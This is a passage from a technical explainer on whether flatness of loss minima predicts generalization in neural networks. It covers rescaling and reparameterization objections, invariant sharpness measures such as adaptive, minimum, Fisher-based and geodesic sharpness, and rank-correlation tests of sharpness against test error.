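Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of a flat minimum suggests measuring the volume of the low-loss region directly, without using curvature. Rescaling causes a different problem for this measure.

Take a small box of weights around a minimum, all with loss below the threshold. If the first layer has n₁ weights and the second has n₂, rescaling by a stretches the box by a in n₁ directions and shrinks it by a in n₂ directions, which multiplies its volume by

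a^(n₁ − n₂).

Every point in the new box has the same loss as the point it came from. A network that classifies handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, has 78,400 weights in the first layer and 1,000 in the second. Rescaling them by 1% therefore multiplies the volume of the box by about 10^334.

The original box and its rescaled copy belong to the same low-loss region, because gradually raising a from 1 transforms one into the other while the loss stays below the threshold. If n₁ is larger than n₂, increasing a makes the copies grow without limit, so the region has infinite volume. If n₂ is larger, decreasing a has the same effect.

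When the two layers have the same number of weights, every copy has the same volume as the original. Dinh and colleagues then choose the scaling factor *a* large enough that the first copy does not overlap the original, and apply the same rescaling repeatedly. This gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume in one connected region.

The low-loss area is easy to compute in the two-weight example, which has one weight in each layer. With a threshold of 0.005, the low-loss region is the strip between the curves y = 0.9/x and y = 1.1/x. Its area between x = 1 and x = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. Between x = 10 and x = 100 the strip is ten times as long and a tenth as thick, so its area is again 0.46. Each further tenfold increase in x adds the same area, so the total area is infinite.

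The theorem applies to every minimum at which neither layer is entirely zero, and to every positive threshold. Raw volume therefore cannot rank these minima, because it is infinite for all of them. Only a weighted volume, or the volume of a limited part of the region, can rank them.

The strip also shows that curvature at one point does not measure the region around it. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same low-loss region, but the second is fifty times as sharp as the first. At (10, 0.1) the strip is thin in the steep direction and correspondingly long in the flat direction. The Hessian measures the thinness but not the length, because the second derivative in the flat direction is zero however long the strip is.

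### Moving the point or changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues also make a broader argument, which researchers often confuse with rescaling because they call both "reparameterization". Rescaling moves a network to a different point in weight space, while the broader argument is about writing the same network's weights in different coordinates. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that rescaling involves one weight space and one loss function, while a change of coordinates involves two weight spaces with a loss function on each.

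The one-weight example with valleys A and B shows how much a change of coordinates can affect sharpness. The bottom of valley A is at w = 2, and the bottom of valley B is at w = 8.5. Suppose we describe the same network by u = 1/w. At a minimum, the second derivative with respect to u is the second derivative with respect to w times (dw/du)², which here equals w⁴.

| | Valley A | Valley B |
|---|---|---|
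| Second derivative in w | 20 | 0.2 |
| Second derivative in u | 320 | 1,044 |
| Width of the low-loss region in w | 0.2 | 2 |
| Width of the low-loss region in u | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| Chance that the initial weight lands in the region | 2% | 20% |

Changing from w to u turns B from the flatter valley into the sharper one. The chance of landing in each region stays the same, provided the initial weight comes from the same distribution as before.

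With many weights, the new Hessian at a minimum is JᵀHJ, where H is the old Hessian and J is the matrix of derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones. This argument applies to every network because it doesn't depend on ReLU or symmetry.

As a simple remedy, Kristiadi and colleagues recommend stating the metric, the rule for measuring distances between settings of the weights, and converting it along with everything else when the coordinates change. In the example, this means continuing to measure distances in w after writing the weight as u. If G is the matrix of the metric, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are the same in all coordinates. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) similarly argues that a flatness measure is meaningful only relative to its own parameter space, and that Dinh and colleagues compared two spaces as if they were one.

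These answers make statements about flatness consistent, but they do not determine which metric to start from. Someone who starts with distances in u will consistently find valley A flatter. These answers also do not address the rescaling argument, as Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge by leaving symmetry for future work. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are in the same space with the same metric, and their top eigenvalues are still 2 and 100.01.

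### Gradients change too

Gradient descent also depends on the coordinates and on the scale of the weights. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, uses this to answer the reparameterization objection. Rescaling can make a nonzero gradient arbitrarily large and concentrate it in a single layer, yet nobody concludes that gradients are useless. People choose one parameterization and keep it throughout training, so it is unclear whether the objection matters in practice.

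The two-weight example shows how much rescaling affects training. A gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the weights from (1.5, 1) to (1.45, 0.925) and lowers the loss from 0.125 to 0.058. The point (15, 0.1) computes the same function as (1.5, 1), but its gradient is (0.05, 7.5). A gradient step from there with the same step size moves the weights to (14.995, −0.65), where the loss is about 58.

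This reply justifies using sharpness to describe training. The path of gradient descent depends on the weights as well as the function they compute, so a quantity that predicts the path can depend on the weights too. One example is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, which limits the step size. The reply also gives a reason to prefer the coordinates in which the training steps take place.

This reply does not make sharpness a property of the function. Training only needs the gradient to give a downhill direction, which it does at every scale, but sharpness is used to rank finished solutions, and rescaling can reverse the ranking. Anyone who claims that one function generalizes better because its minimum is flatter still needs to explain why the scale of the weights would matter for new data. Granziol does not use the reply to defend flatness, and goes on to argue on other grounds that Hessian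 measures predict accuracy poorly.

### Rescaling the prior as well

Another reply starts from weight decay, which adds ½γ‖w‖² to the loss so that training favours small weights. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, interpret it as a prior: before seeing any data, we expect each weight to follow a bell curve around zero with variance 1/γ. They judge a model by its evidence, the probability it gives to the training labels when averaged over all weights drawn from the prior. Near a minimum, and up to a constant,

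−ln(evidence) ≈ C + ½ Σ ln(λᵢ/γ),

where C is the loss including weight decay and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of its Hessian. Low curvature increases the evidence, but only the ratio of curvature to γ counts.

Smith and Le argue that anyone who rescales the weights must also rescale the weight decay, because otherwise the model has changed. The effects of the two rescalings then cancel. With γ = 0.01, the two terms of the formula are about 0.01 and 2.65 at (1, 1). Rescaling by 10 moves this point to (10, 0.1) and changes the proper weight decay to 0.0001 for x and 1 for y, which leaves both terms unchanged.

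The older argument for flatness still holds under rescaling, because Hinton and van Camp's log(Q/P) doesn't change when the range of acceptable weights and the prior range are rescaled together. Dinh and colleagues attribute the problem with flatness to its lack of this invariance. Curvature relative to a prior is therefore easier to defend than curvature alone.

Smith and Le note that some changes of coordinates alter the approximation even though the evidence itself stays the same. For example, Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network, rewrote it with weight normalization and recomputed its approximate log evidence in the ordinary way. The result fell from −212.7 to −227.1, although the part due to the loss was −143.4 both times. The difference came from the extra parameters that weight normalization adds and from the Hessian's determinant.

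Granziol objects that, in practice, people keep γ fixed. If γ is 0.01 for both weights, the terms at (10, 0.1) are 0.50 and 4.61, so nothing cancels and the two versions of the function get different scores. But weight decay then also separates the versions. The penalty is fifty times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so (10, 0.1) is no longer a minimum, and training with weight decay would slowly move the weights along the curve until they were equal. A fixed prior thus rules out many of the rescaled versions, but the sharpness of those that remain depends partly on the prior.

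In a recent version of this reply, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with the size of the weights in a PAC-Bayes bound, a guaranteed upper limit on the error on new data. Simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other, so their combination changes less than sharpness does. This only partly protects the bound from rescaling. In the two-weight example, the trace and the squared length of the weights are both x² + y², so they rise together, and the bound would be much worse at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1) for the same function.

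### Whether training reaches the rescaled points

Dinh and colleagues construct their sharp minima by hand, and training might never end at such lopsided points. Some theory supports this reply, because the loss is constant along the curve of rescaled networks and the gradient therefore has no component along it. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves this for continuous symmetries in general. In the two-weight example, the gradient (xy − 1)(y, x) is always perpendicular to the curve's direction, (x, −y).

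Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, show that gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps one quantity constant for every neuron in a ReLU network: the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. In the example this quantity is x² − y². It is 1.25 both at the starting point (1.5, 1) and at (1.34, 0.74), where training with very small steps ends. At (10, 0.1) it is 99.99, so training can get there only if x is already about 10 or more at the start. In networks that start with small weights, the difference between the two sums starts small and stays small.

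Real training takes finite steps, which make the balance drift. In the two-weight example, a step of size η multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)², so moderate steps bring the weights closer to balance. Du and colleagues study the related problem of splitting a matrix into two factors and prove that the factors remain nearly balanced if the step size decreases fast enough.

Marion and Chizat bound the sharpness that training reaches in networks without activation functions, when the weights start small and there is enough data to determine the best function uniquely. After training with infinitely small steps, the top eigenvalue is at most 4κ times the lowest possible value for that function, where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest variances of the data along different directions. If the data vary equally in all directions, the top eigenvalue is at most four times the lowest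 value, whatever the depth or width of the network.

This makes comparisons between networks more credible when they share an architecture, an initialization and a training procedure, since none of them is likely to have an extremely lopsided scale. The remaining differences in sharpness may still not reflect differences between functions. A factor of four is small compared with the factors Dinh and colleagues can produce, but it could still reverse which of two solutions is sharper.

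Training can also produce the same function at different levels of sharpness without deliberate rescaling. In Marion and Chizat's experiments, networks that started from small weights ended near the lowest possible sharpness, regardless of the step size η. With larger initial weights, the final sharpness rose until it levelled off at 2/η. All the successful runs learned essentially the same function.

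## How to choose a measure that rescaling cannot change

When rescaling multiplies a weight by a, it divides the second derivative of the loss along that weight by a². The squared weight times its second derivative therefore stays the same. In the two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)², the second derivatives at a minimum are y² for x and x² for y, so

x²·y² + y²·x² = 2

at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and at every other minimum.

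Measures that use this kind of cancellation differ in which other changes to the weights leave their values the same. A measure that stays the same under more kinds of change distinguishes fewer solutions, so the right choice depends on what the measurement is for.

### Multiplying curvature by squared weights

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define the worst-case version as

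the largest L(w + d) − L(w) over all steps d with Σ(dᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

With ρ = 0.1, a step from (10, 0.1) can change x by at most 1 and y by at most 0.01. The worst-case rise in loss is 0.0107 at every minimum of the two-weight loss, whereas the ordinary version gives 0.5002 at (10, 0.1). The average version draws each dᵢ from a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. For small ρ, the average rise at a minimum is ½ρ² Σwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, and the worst-case rise is ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of the matrix with entries |wᵢ|Hᵢⱼ|wⱼ|.

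To prove that the measure is invariant, suppose a rescaling multiplies each weight wᵢ by a factor cᵢ without changing the network's function. A step d from the old point and a step with entries cᵢdᵢ from the new point change every weight by the same percentage and lead to networks that compute the same function. The search for the worst step therefore covers the same losses at both points, so the maximum is the same. The proof applies to any such rescaling, including one factor per layer, one factor per neuron, or a factor on the weights in front of a normalization layer. In the many transformers that use the GELU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, rescaling preserves the function only approximately, so the measure is only approximately constant.

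Adaptive sharpness is practical to compute for large networks. The average version requires only evaluations of the loss. For the worst-case version, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a form of gradient ascent that adjusts the step size automatically, and about 20 steps were usually enough.

Its main weakness is that it treats zero as a special value. A weight of exactly zero cannot move at all, however much the loss depends on it. Results can also depend on how a program stores its numbers. If the program stores a scale factor of 1.1 as its difference from 1, the weight is 0.1 instead of 1.1, and the same ρ allows a change only one eleventh as large.

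Once a classifier makes no training errors, its adaptive sharpness, like ordinary sharpness, keeps falling as the last layer's weights grow. Tsuzuku and colleagues (2020) proposed dividing the class scores for each input by their standard deviation across classes, so that the overall scale of those weights no longer matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this for some of their measurements.

The same Tsuzuku paper derives a related measure from PAC-Bayes theory by adding noise to the weights and choosing its size to minimize the sum of two terms. For noise of standard deviation σ in a layer with weights W and Hessian trace T, the first term is the rise in loss, which grows like σ²T, and the second is a complexity penalty, which grows like ‖W‖²/σ². The minimum sum is 2‖W‖√T, which stays the same when the whole layer is rescaled. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*,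 object that the full method needs a slow and numerically unstable approximation of the Hessian's diagonal.

Rangamani and colleagues (2019) use the top eigenvalue of the Hessian after redefining distances in weight space so that rescaling does not change them. Petzka and colleagues (2021) combine Hessian traces with the size of the weights in a measure called relative flatness. According to *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025), rescaling layers or neurons does not change this measure. The older measure of Keskar and colleagues lets a weight move by ε(|wᵢ| + 1), which only partly scales with the weight. The added 1 dominates when weights are small, so rescaling still changes the result.

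### Taking the flattest copy

Ibayashi and colleagues avoid the choice between rescaled copies by always using the flattest one. Their minimum sharpness is the lowest Hessian trace among all the copies that one can make by giving each layer its own factor, with the factors multiplying to 1. If layer d contributes T_d to the trace, multiplying the layer by α_d changes its contribution to T_d/α_d². The total is lowest when all D layers contribute equally, which gives

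minimum sharpness = D · (T₁ · T₂ · … · T_D)^(1/D).

In the two-weight example this is 2√(y²x²) = 2 at every minimum.

For a ReLU classifier with cross-entropy loss, computing T_d does not require second derivatives. If the other layers stay fixed, each class score is a piecewise linear function of one layer's weights, so all the curvature comes from the step that turns scores into probabilities. For one example, the layer's contribution is

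Σ p_k‖g_k‖² − ‖Σ p_k g_k‖²,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and g_k is the gradient of its score with respect to the layer. With K classes, this takes K + 1 gradients per example. In a test with 1,000 examples, Ibayashi and colleagues reduced the time for a fully connected network from 12.23 seconds to 0.021, and for a convolutional network from 21.22 seconds to 0.334. The advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows, since a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,001 gradients per example. The simple formula also holds only for networks without biases.

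Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, show what the flattest copy reveals about a function in networks without activation functions. They use the top eigenvalue instead of the trace and assume that the training inputs vary equally in all directions. When the loss is half the squared error, the lowest top eigenvalue among all networks that compute the function is

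m · s^(2 − 2/m),

where m is the number of layers and s is the largest factor by which the function stretches any input. Two functions with the same largest stretch therefore get the same score, however much they differ otherwise. With two layers and s = 1 the formula gives 2, which matches the two-weight example.

They also describe a blind spot in curvature measured on training data. Suppose one pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel do not affect the training loss, so changing them does not change the loss surface around the minimum. But networks that differ only in these weights can respond very differently to a new image in which the pixel is bright. Multiplying the curvature by the squared weights does not help, because the curvature along these weights is zero.

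Researchers often compare the flatness of two solutions by eye on a plot of the loss along the straight line between them, which can fail to show that one is sharper. On the line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), the loss at a fraction t of the way is 32.8·t²(1 − t)². The plot is symmetric, so both ends look equally sharp, although the top eigenvalue is fifty times as large at (10, 0.1). Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that this happens whenever the line joins the flattest minimum of a two-weight network to a sharper one.

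### Rescaling layers and rescaling neurons

Some measures that researchers describe as invariant withstand only layer-wise rescaling, in which all neurons in a layer share one factor. Neuron-wise rescaling allows a different factor for each neuron. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show the difference:

f(z) = v₁·ReLU(u₁z) + v₂·ReLU(u₂z).

The only training example has input 1 and correct output 2, and the loss is half the squared error. When all four weights equal 1, the network fits the example exactly. Rescaling only the first neuron by 10 gives u₁ = 10 and v₁ = 0.1.

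| Measure | All weights 1 | First neuron rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 102.01 |
| Squared length of each layer times its trace, summed | 8 | 204.02 |
| Minimum sharpness, one factor per layer | 4 | 20.2 |
| Σwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ | 4 | 4 |

Minimum sharpness changes because no single factor for the whole layer can undo the rescaling of one neuron. The product of a layer's total squared length and its total curvature changes for a similar reason, since it pairs the large weights of one neuron with the large curvatures of another. Only the sum that pairs each weight with its own curvature stays at 4.

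One could extend minimum sharpness to allow a separate rescaling factor for each neuron. In a deep network the minimum has no simple formula, because each weight connects two neurons, and its curvature depends on both of their factors. But the minimization is convex in the logarithms of the factors, so a computer can solve it.

Even a measure that rescaling cannot change can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. The weights u = (1, 1) and v = (2, 0) also compute 2·ReLU(z), but Σwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is 8 instead of 4. Rescaling cannot turn the original network into this one. Outgoing weight can move from one hidden neuron to the other without changing the output, because both neurons respond identically to every input.

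### Dividing curvature by the Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix F protects against many more changes. It is the average of ggᵀ over inputs and labels, where each label is drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities for the input and g is the gradient of that label's log-probability. For a small step d, dᵀFd measures how far the network's output probabilities move.

The Fisher matrix F depends on the weights only through the model's outputs, so rescaling changes it the same way it changes the Hessian H at a minimum. The eigenvalues of F⁻¹H therefore stay the same. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) uses their sum, tr(F⁻¹H), and calls it Riemannian sharpness. Jang and colleagues (2022) earlier proposed another measure based on the Fisher matrix and used it as a penalty during training.

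This ratio stays the same under every smooth change of coordinates, but so does any curvature measured with a correctly converted metric. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore see this invariance as no reason to prefer the Fisher matrix. The advantage of using the Fisher matrix instead of ordinary distance is that the ratio also has the same value at all rescaled copies of a network within one weight space.

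However, F has no inverse in networks whose weights can be rescaled without changing the outputs, because it has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the rescaling. In the two-weight example, F has y² and x² on the diagonal and xy off it, so its determinant is zero. Ahmed and colleagues assume for their main theorem that F has only positive eigenvalues. Kristiadi and colleagues note that this assumption fails in any network with more weights than the data can determine.

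The usual remedy is to add a small constant to F before inverting it. Ahmed and colleagues also keep only the diagonals, since F and H are too large to store, and compute

Σ Hᵢᵢ / (Fᵢᵢ + λ).

This is feasible to compute because it uses gradients for the Fisher entries and Hessian-vector products for the curvatures, but it is no longer exactly invariant. With λ = 0.01, it gives 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1). Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that exact invariance would require an estimate with more structure, such as K-FAC, which approximates each layer's part of F by a product of two small matrices. Kristiadi and colleagues observe that training methods based on K-FAC are invariant only under a limited class of changes.

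### Treating all copies as one point

Another approach is to treat all symmetric copies of a network as a single point and measure flatness in the resulting space, called a quotient. In the two-weight example, each curve on which xy is constant becomes one point, identified by its value of xy. The measure ignores the part of any small step in weight space that runs along the curve, since that part leaves the function unchanged, and counts only the part that crosses the curve.

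This matters most for transformers, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the query and key matrices of an attention layer leaves the layer's output unchanged. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Da Silva and colleagues calculate that in a layer with four d × d matrices, these symmetries make 2d² of the 4d² weights redundant. Low-rank adapters, the pairs of small matrices that people often train instead of a model's full weights, have the same kind of symmetry.

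These changes can alter adaptive sharpness because they mix weights instead of multiplying each one separately. Suppose an attention score is g₁h₁ + g₂h₂, the correct score is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With g = h = (1, 0), the sum Σwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives g = h = (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the score the same, but the sum falls to 1.

Da Silva and colleagues define geodesic sharpness to deal with such cases:

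1. Choose a metric that gives corresponding steps the same length at all copies of a network.
2. Take a step of length at most ρ and remove the part that leaves the function unchanged.
3. Follow the step along a geodesic, the counterpart of a straight line under the chosen metric.
4. Search for the step that raises the loss the most.

If G and H are the two matrices whose product GHᵀ the layer uses, one suitable metric gives a step (dG, dH) the squared length

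tr[(GᵀG)⁻¹dGᵀdG + (HᵀH)⁻¹dHᵀdH].

For attention layers, the method approximates the geodesic by a straight step plus a second-order correction. Without the correction, and with a suitable metric, it reduces to adaptive sharpness. The search uses only gradients, so it takes less computation than methods that use the Hessian. It requires GᵀG and HᵀH to be invertible, which da Silva and colleagues ensure by adding a small constant.

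The choice of metric remains open, and it can change how minima rank by sharpness. For the two-weight network, da Silva and colleagues' two metrics become dx²/x² + dy²/y² and y²dx² + x²dy², and rescaling changes neither. The table shows the geodesic sharpness under each metric at a perfect fit, with ρ = 0.1 and a correct output of 1 or 3.

| Squared length of a step | Correct output 1 | Correct output 3 |
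|---|---|---|
| dx²/x² + dy²/y² | 0.0115 | 0.104 |
| y²dx² + x²dy² | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The network with the larger output is nine times as sharp as the other network under the metric in the first row. The two networks are equally sharp under the other metric, because a step's length under that metric depends only on how much the step changes the output. Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing a metric to choosing a preconditioner, the rule an optimizer uses to scale its steps.

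The symmetries built into the measure must also match the model's architecture. In *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang (2026) report that rotary position encoding, which many language models use, reduces the query–key symmetry of an attention unit from k² dimensions to k, where k is the size of its query and key vectors. For k = 128, the symmetry drops from 16,384 dimensions to 128. A measure designed for the larger symmetry would leave out more than 16,000 directions that change the model's function.

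The construction also fails at some points. Dong and Cheng list the cases for networks with one hidden layer. A neuron may have incoming or outgoing weights that are all zero, two neurons may respond to the same inputs in the same way, or the neurons' outputs may depend on one another in other ways. At these points, some changes outside the listed symmetries also preserve the function. The weights u = (1, 1) and v = (2, 0) have the first two defects.

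### What complete invariance costs

The tie in the last table is an example of a general problem. When a network fits every training example exactly and the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian H is the average of ggᵀ over the examples, where g is the gradient of the network's output. If we treat each output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix F for the training inputs is the same average. The ratio of F to H is therefore 1 in every direction that affects the outputs on the training data, and the trace of the ratio, restricted to those directions, equals the number of such directions.

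For the two-weight network, the count is 1 at every minimum, whatever the correct output is. For a network with a single output, a million weights and 60,000 training examples, the count is 60,000 if the examples' gradients are linearly independent. Every such network that fits the data has the same count, however well it handles new inputs.

The same thing happens on a quotient. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient. He proves that for a perfect fit with squared loss, this trace equals the average squared length of the output's gradient under the chosen metric. Dong and Cheng recommend a metric derived from the network's outputs on a sample of data. If that sample is the training set, the average equals the number of dimensions of the quotient.

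Classifiers fit this argument closely but not exactly. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) prove that F and H also coincide for the usual classification loss if the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies and if the network's errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs.

In a ReLU classifier without normalization layers, the diagonals of F and H agree even without these conditions, because each class score is a piecewise linear function of any single weight. Ahmed and colleagues' estimate then becomes Σ Fᵢᵢ/(Fᵢᵢ + λ), apart from sampling errors, which is roughly the number of weights whose Fisher entry exceeds λ. They tested a ReLU classifier for handwritten digits, and differences in its score probably reflect how many entries fell below λ. Fisher entries shrink as a network becomes more confident, so longer training alone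 can lower the score.

Volume suffers the same fate as curvature. Suppose the loss curves upward in r directions around a minimum and is constant in the others, which makes the minimum non-degenerate. Across those r directions, the region with loss below ε is an ellipsoid with volume

V_r · (2ε)^(r/2) / √(product of the r nonzero eigenvalues of H),

where V_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. Measuring volume with the Fisher metric multiplies this by the square root of the product of F's nonzero eigenvalues. Since F equals H, the products cancel and leave V_r·(2ε)^(r/2), which is the same for every non-degenerate minimum with the same r. In the two-weight example, the strip between xy = 0.9 and xy = 1.1 has a Fisher width of 0.2 everywhere, because Fisher distance measures how far the output moves. Kristiadi and colleagues note that a uniform distribution over Fisher volume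 is known in statistics as the Jeffreys prior. Such a prior favours none of these minima over the others.

An even broader invariance would merge solutions that disagree on new data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) groups together all weights connected by a smooth path along which every prediction on a given dataset stays the same. If the dataset is the training set, a connected set of perfect solutions becomes one point. For the network that predicts w₁ + w₂ on its only training example, this merges (0.5, 0.5) with (3, −2), although they predict 0 and 5 on the new example.

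### Adding back what a ranking needs

To rank solutions that fit the data equally well, a measure must depend on something that the training outputs do not determine. Minimum sharpness can still rank functions because it uses ordinary distance in weight space and takes the lowest sharpness among the rescaled copies of each network. Adaptive sharpness measures changes to the weights relative to the size of the weights. Both choices are conventions, and a different choice could reverse the ranking.

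A prior over the weights is easier to justify. Shoham and colleagues use weight decay, which amounts to a bell-curve prior, and propose the soft rank

Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + γ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H and γ is the strength of the weight decay. An eigenvalue far above γ counts as nearly 1, and one far below it as nearly 0. With γ = 0.01, a minimum with eigenvalues 1 and 1 has a soft rank of 1.98, while one with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001 has a soft rank of 1.08. A plain count would give 2 for both.

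Rescaling can still change the soft rank when γ stays fixed, but Shoham and colleagues reply that this rescaling also changes the weight-decay penalty. As γ approaches zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling cannot change. In that limit the measure no longer depends on scale, but it also cannot distinguish minima whose Hessians have equal rank.

Shoham and colleagues also show that whether flatness is desirable can depend on the purpose of the measurement. If the aim is to recover a model's true weights from data, the expected squared error is proportional to the trace of H⁻¹ under standard conditions, so sharp minima are better. Someone studying an optimizer might instead take the metric from the optimizer's steps. Kristiadi and colleagues did this for Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, and found that its minima were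 much sharper than those of SGD.

The distribution of the starting weights is the natural ingredient in a measure of how often training finds a solution, because the probability of a region under that distribution does not depend on the coordinates.

| Measure | Unchanged by | What it still distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness | Any function-preserving change that multiplies each weight by its own factor | Functions, but also copies that differ by a mixing of attention weights |
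| Minimum sharpness | Rescaling with one factor per layer | Functions, but also copies whose neurons have uneven scales |
| Trace of F⁻¹H, restricted to directions that affect the outputs | All smooth changes of coordinates and all continuous symmetries | At a perfect fit with squared loss, only the number of such directions |
| Diagonal estimate of Ahmed and colleagues | Rescaling, approximately | In ReLU classifiers, roughly how many weights have Fisher entries above λ |
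| Geodesic sharpness | The symmetries for which its metric was designed, including those of attention | Functions under some metrics, almost nothing at a perfect fit under others |
| Soft rank | Swapping neurons, and rescaling only as γ approaches zero | How many curvatures are large compared with the weight decay |

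## How to test flatness against accuracy on new data

According to the flat-minima hypothesis, if several networks fit the same training data, the flatter ones should make fewer errors on new data. Testing this requires many networks that fit the training data about equally well but differ in test error, the share of held-out examples they get wrong. Repeated runs of the same training procedure often end with similar test errors, so researchers vary something such as the batch size, the optimizer or the number of wrong labels in the training data. They then check whether sharpness and test error rise together.

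The usual measure of how well sharpness tracks test error is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the sharper one has the higher test error and −1 if it has the lower, and τ is the average over all pairs. It is 1 if the rankings by sharpness and test error agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Some studies replace test error with the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. The two are equal when a network makes no mistakes on its training data.

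### Batch size

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on handwritten digits, speech and small photographs. They used batches of 256 examples, then batches containing a tenth of the training data, and repeated every run from five random starting points. For all six networks, the larger batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points and gave solutions about 9 to 220 times as sharp.

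Four of the results concern CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two sharpness columns show sharpness measured within boxes of different widths around the solution.

| Network | Batches | Test error | Sharpness, wider box | Sharpness, narrower box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Small | 19.96% | 28.6 | 7.1 |
| Shallow | Large | 22.74% | 707 | 227 |
| Deep | Small | 10.76% | 8.7 | 2.1 |
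| Deep | Large | 12.74% | 925 | 175 |

Four networks make six pairs. With the wider box, the sharper network has the higher error in four pairs and the lower error in two, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Both exceptions involve the deep network trained with large batches, which is the sharpest of the four but more accurate than either shallow one. With the narrower box, that network is no longer the sharpest, and τ rises to 0.67. If we compare only networks that differ only in batch size, τ is 1 for both boxes. Support for the hypothesis is therefore weak, moderate or perfect, depending on the box and on which pairs we compare.

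Keskar and colleagues attribute the effect to the noise of small batches, which can push the weights out of a narrow valley but not a wide one. To examine this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 passes through the data, saved a copy after each pass, and continued training each copy with large batches. The runs that started from the earliest copies still ended at sharp solutions with no gain in accuracy.

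Changing the batch size also changes the number of training steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes 196 steps with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments showed that the loss of accuracy with large batches came from taking fewer steps, and that adjusting the number of steps eliminated it. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) uses this remedy. The survey also describes training on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. The method was to increase the step size in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up.

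Large batches therefore do not have to reduce accuracy. This finding would still be consistent with a link between flatness and accuracy if the extra steps also made the solutions flatter. But Keskar and colleagues had already found that adding altered copies of the training images or using adversarial training helped large-batch networks recover some of their accuracy, even though the networks remained relatively sharp.

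### Many settings at once

If batch size affects both sharpness and accuracy, the two will be correlated even if neither influences the other. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by varying seven settings: batch size, step size, depth, width, weight decay, the optimizer and the rate of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and compared 40 measures that might predict the generalization gap. They stopped every run at the same training loss, which matters because sharpness keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident.

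A high τ across such a pool can still mislead. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that detects a network's depth perfectly but ranks networks of equal depth at random. In their pool, this measure would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also calculate τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, average the results for each setting, and then average over the seven settings. The depth measure scores only 0.11 on this final average.

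For the four CIFAR-10 networks, measured with the wider box, batch size scores 1 because the flatter network is more accurate in both comparisons between small and large batches. Depth scores 0 because the deeper network is more accurate at both batch sizes, but is flatter with small batches and sharper with large ones. The final score is the average of the two, 0.5.

By these methods, sharpness measures predicted the generalization gap better than any other kind of measure. The best included the worst-case measure of Keskar and colleagues and several measures from PAC-Bayes bounds. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly. One of them, a bound that multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, had a strong negative correlation with the gap.

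This was the strongest broad evidence for the flat-minima hypothesis, but averages can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examines 24 measures, derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, in 1.6 million ranking tests. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one set of experimental conditions. Some were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions on images of house numbers, but none was reliable across both image collections. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile, and its comparison includes measures based on flatness.

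### Adaptive sharpness in larger networks

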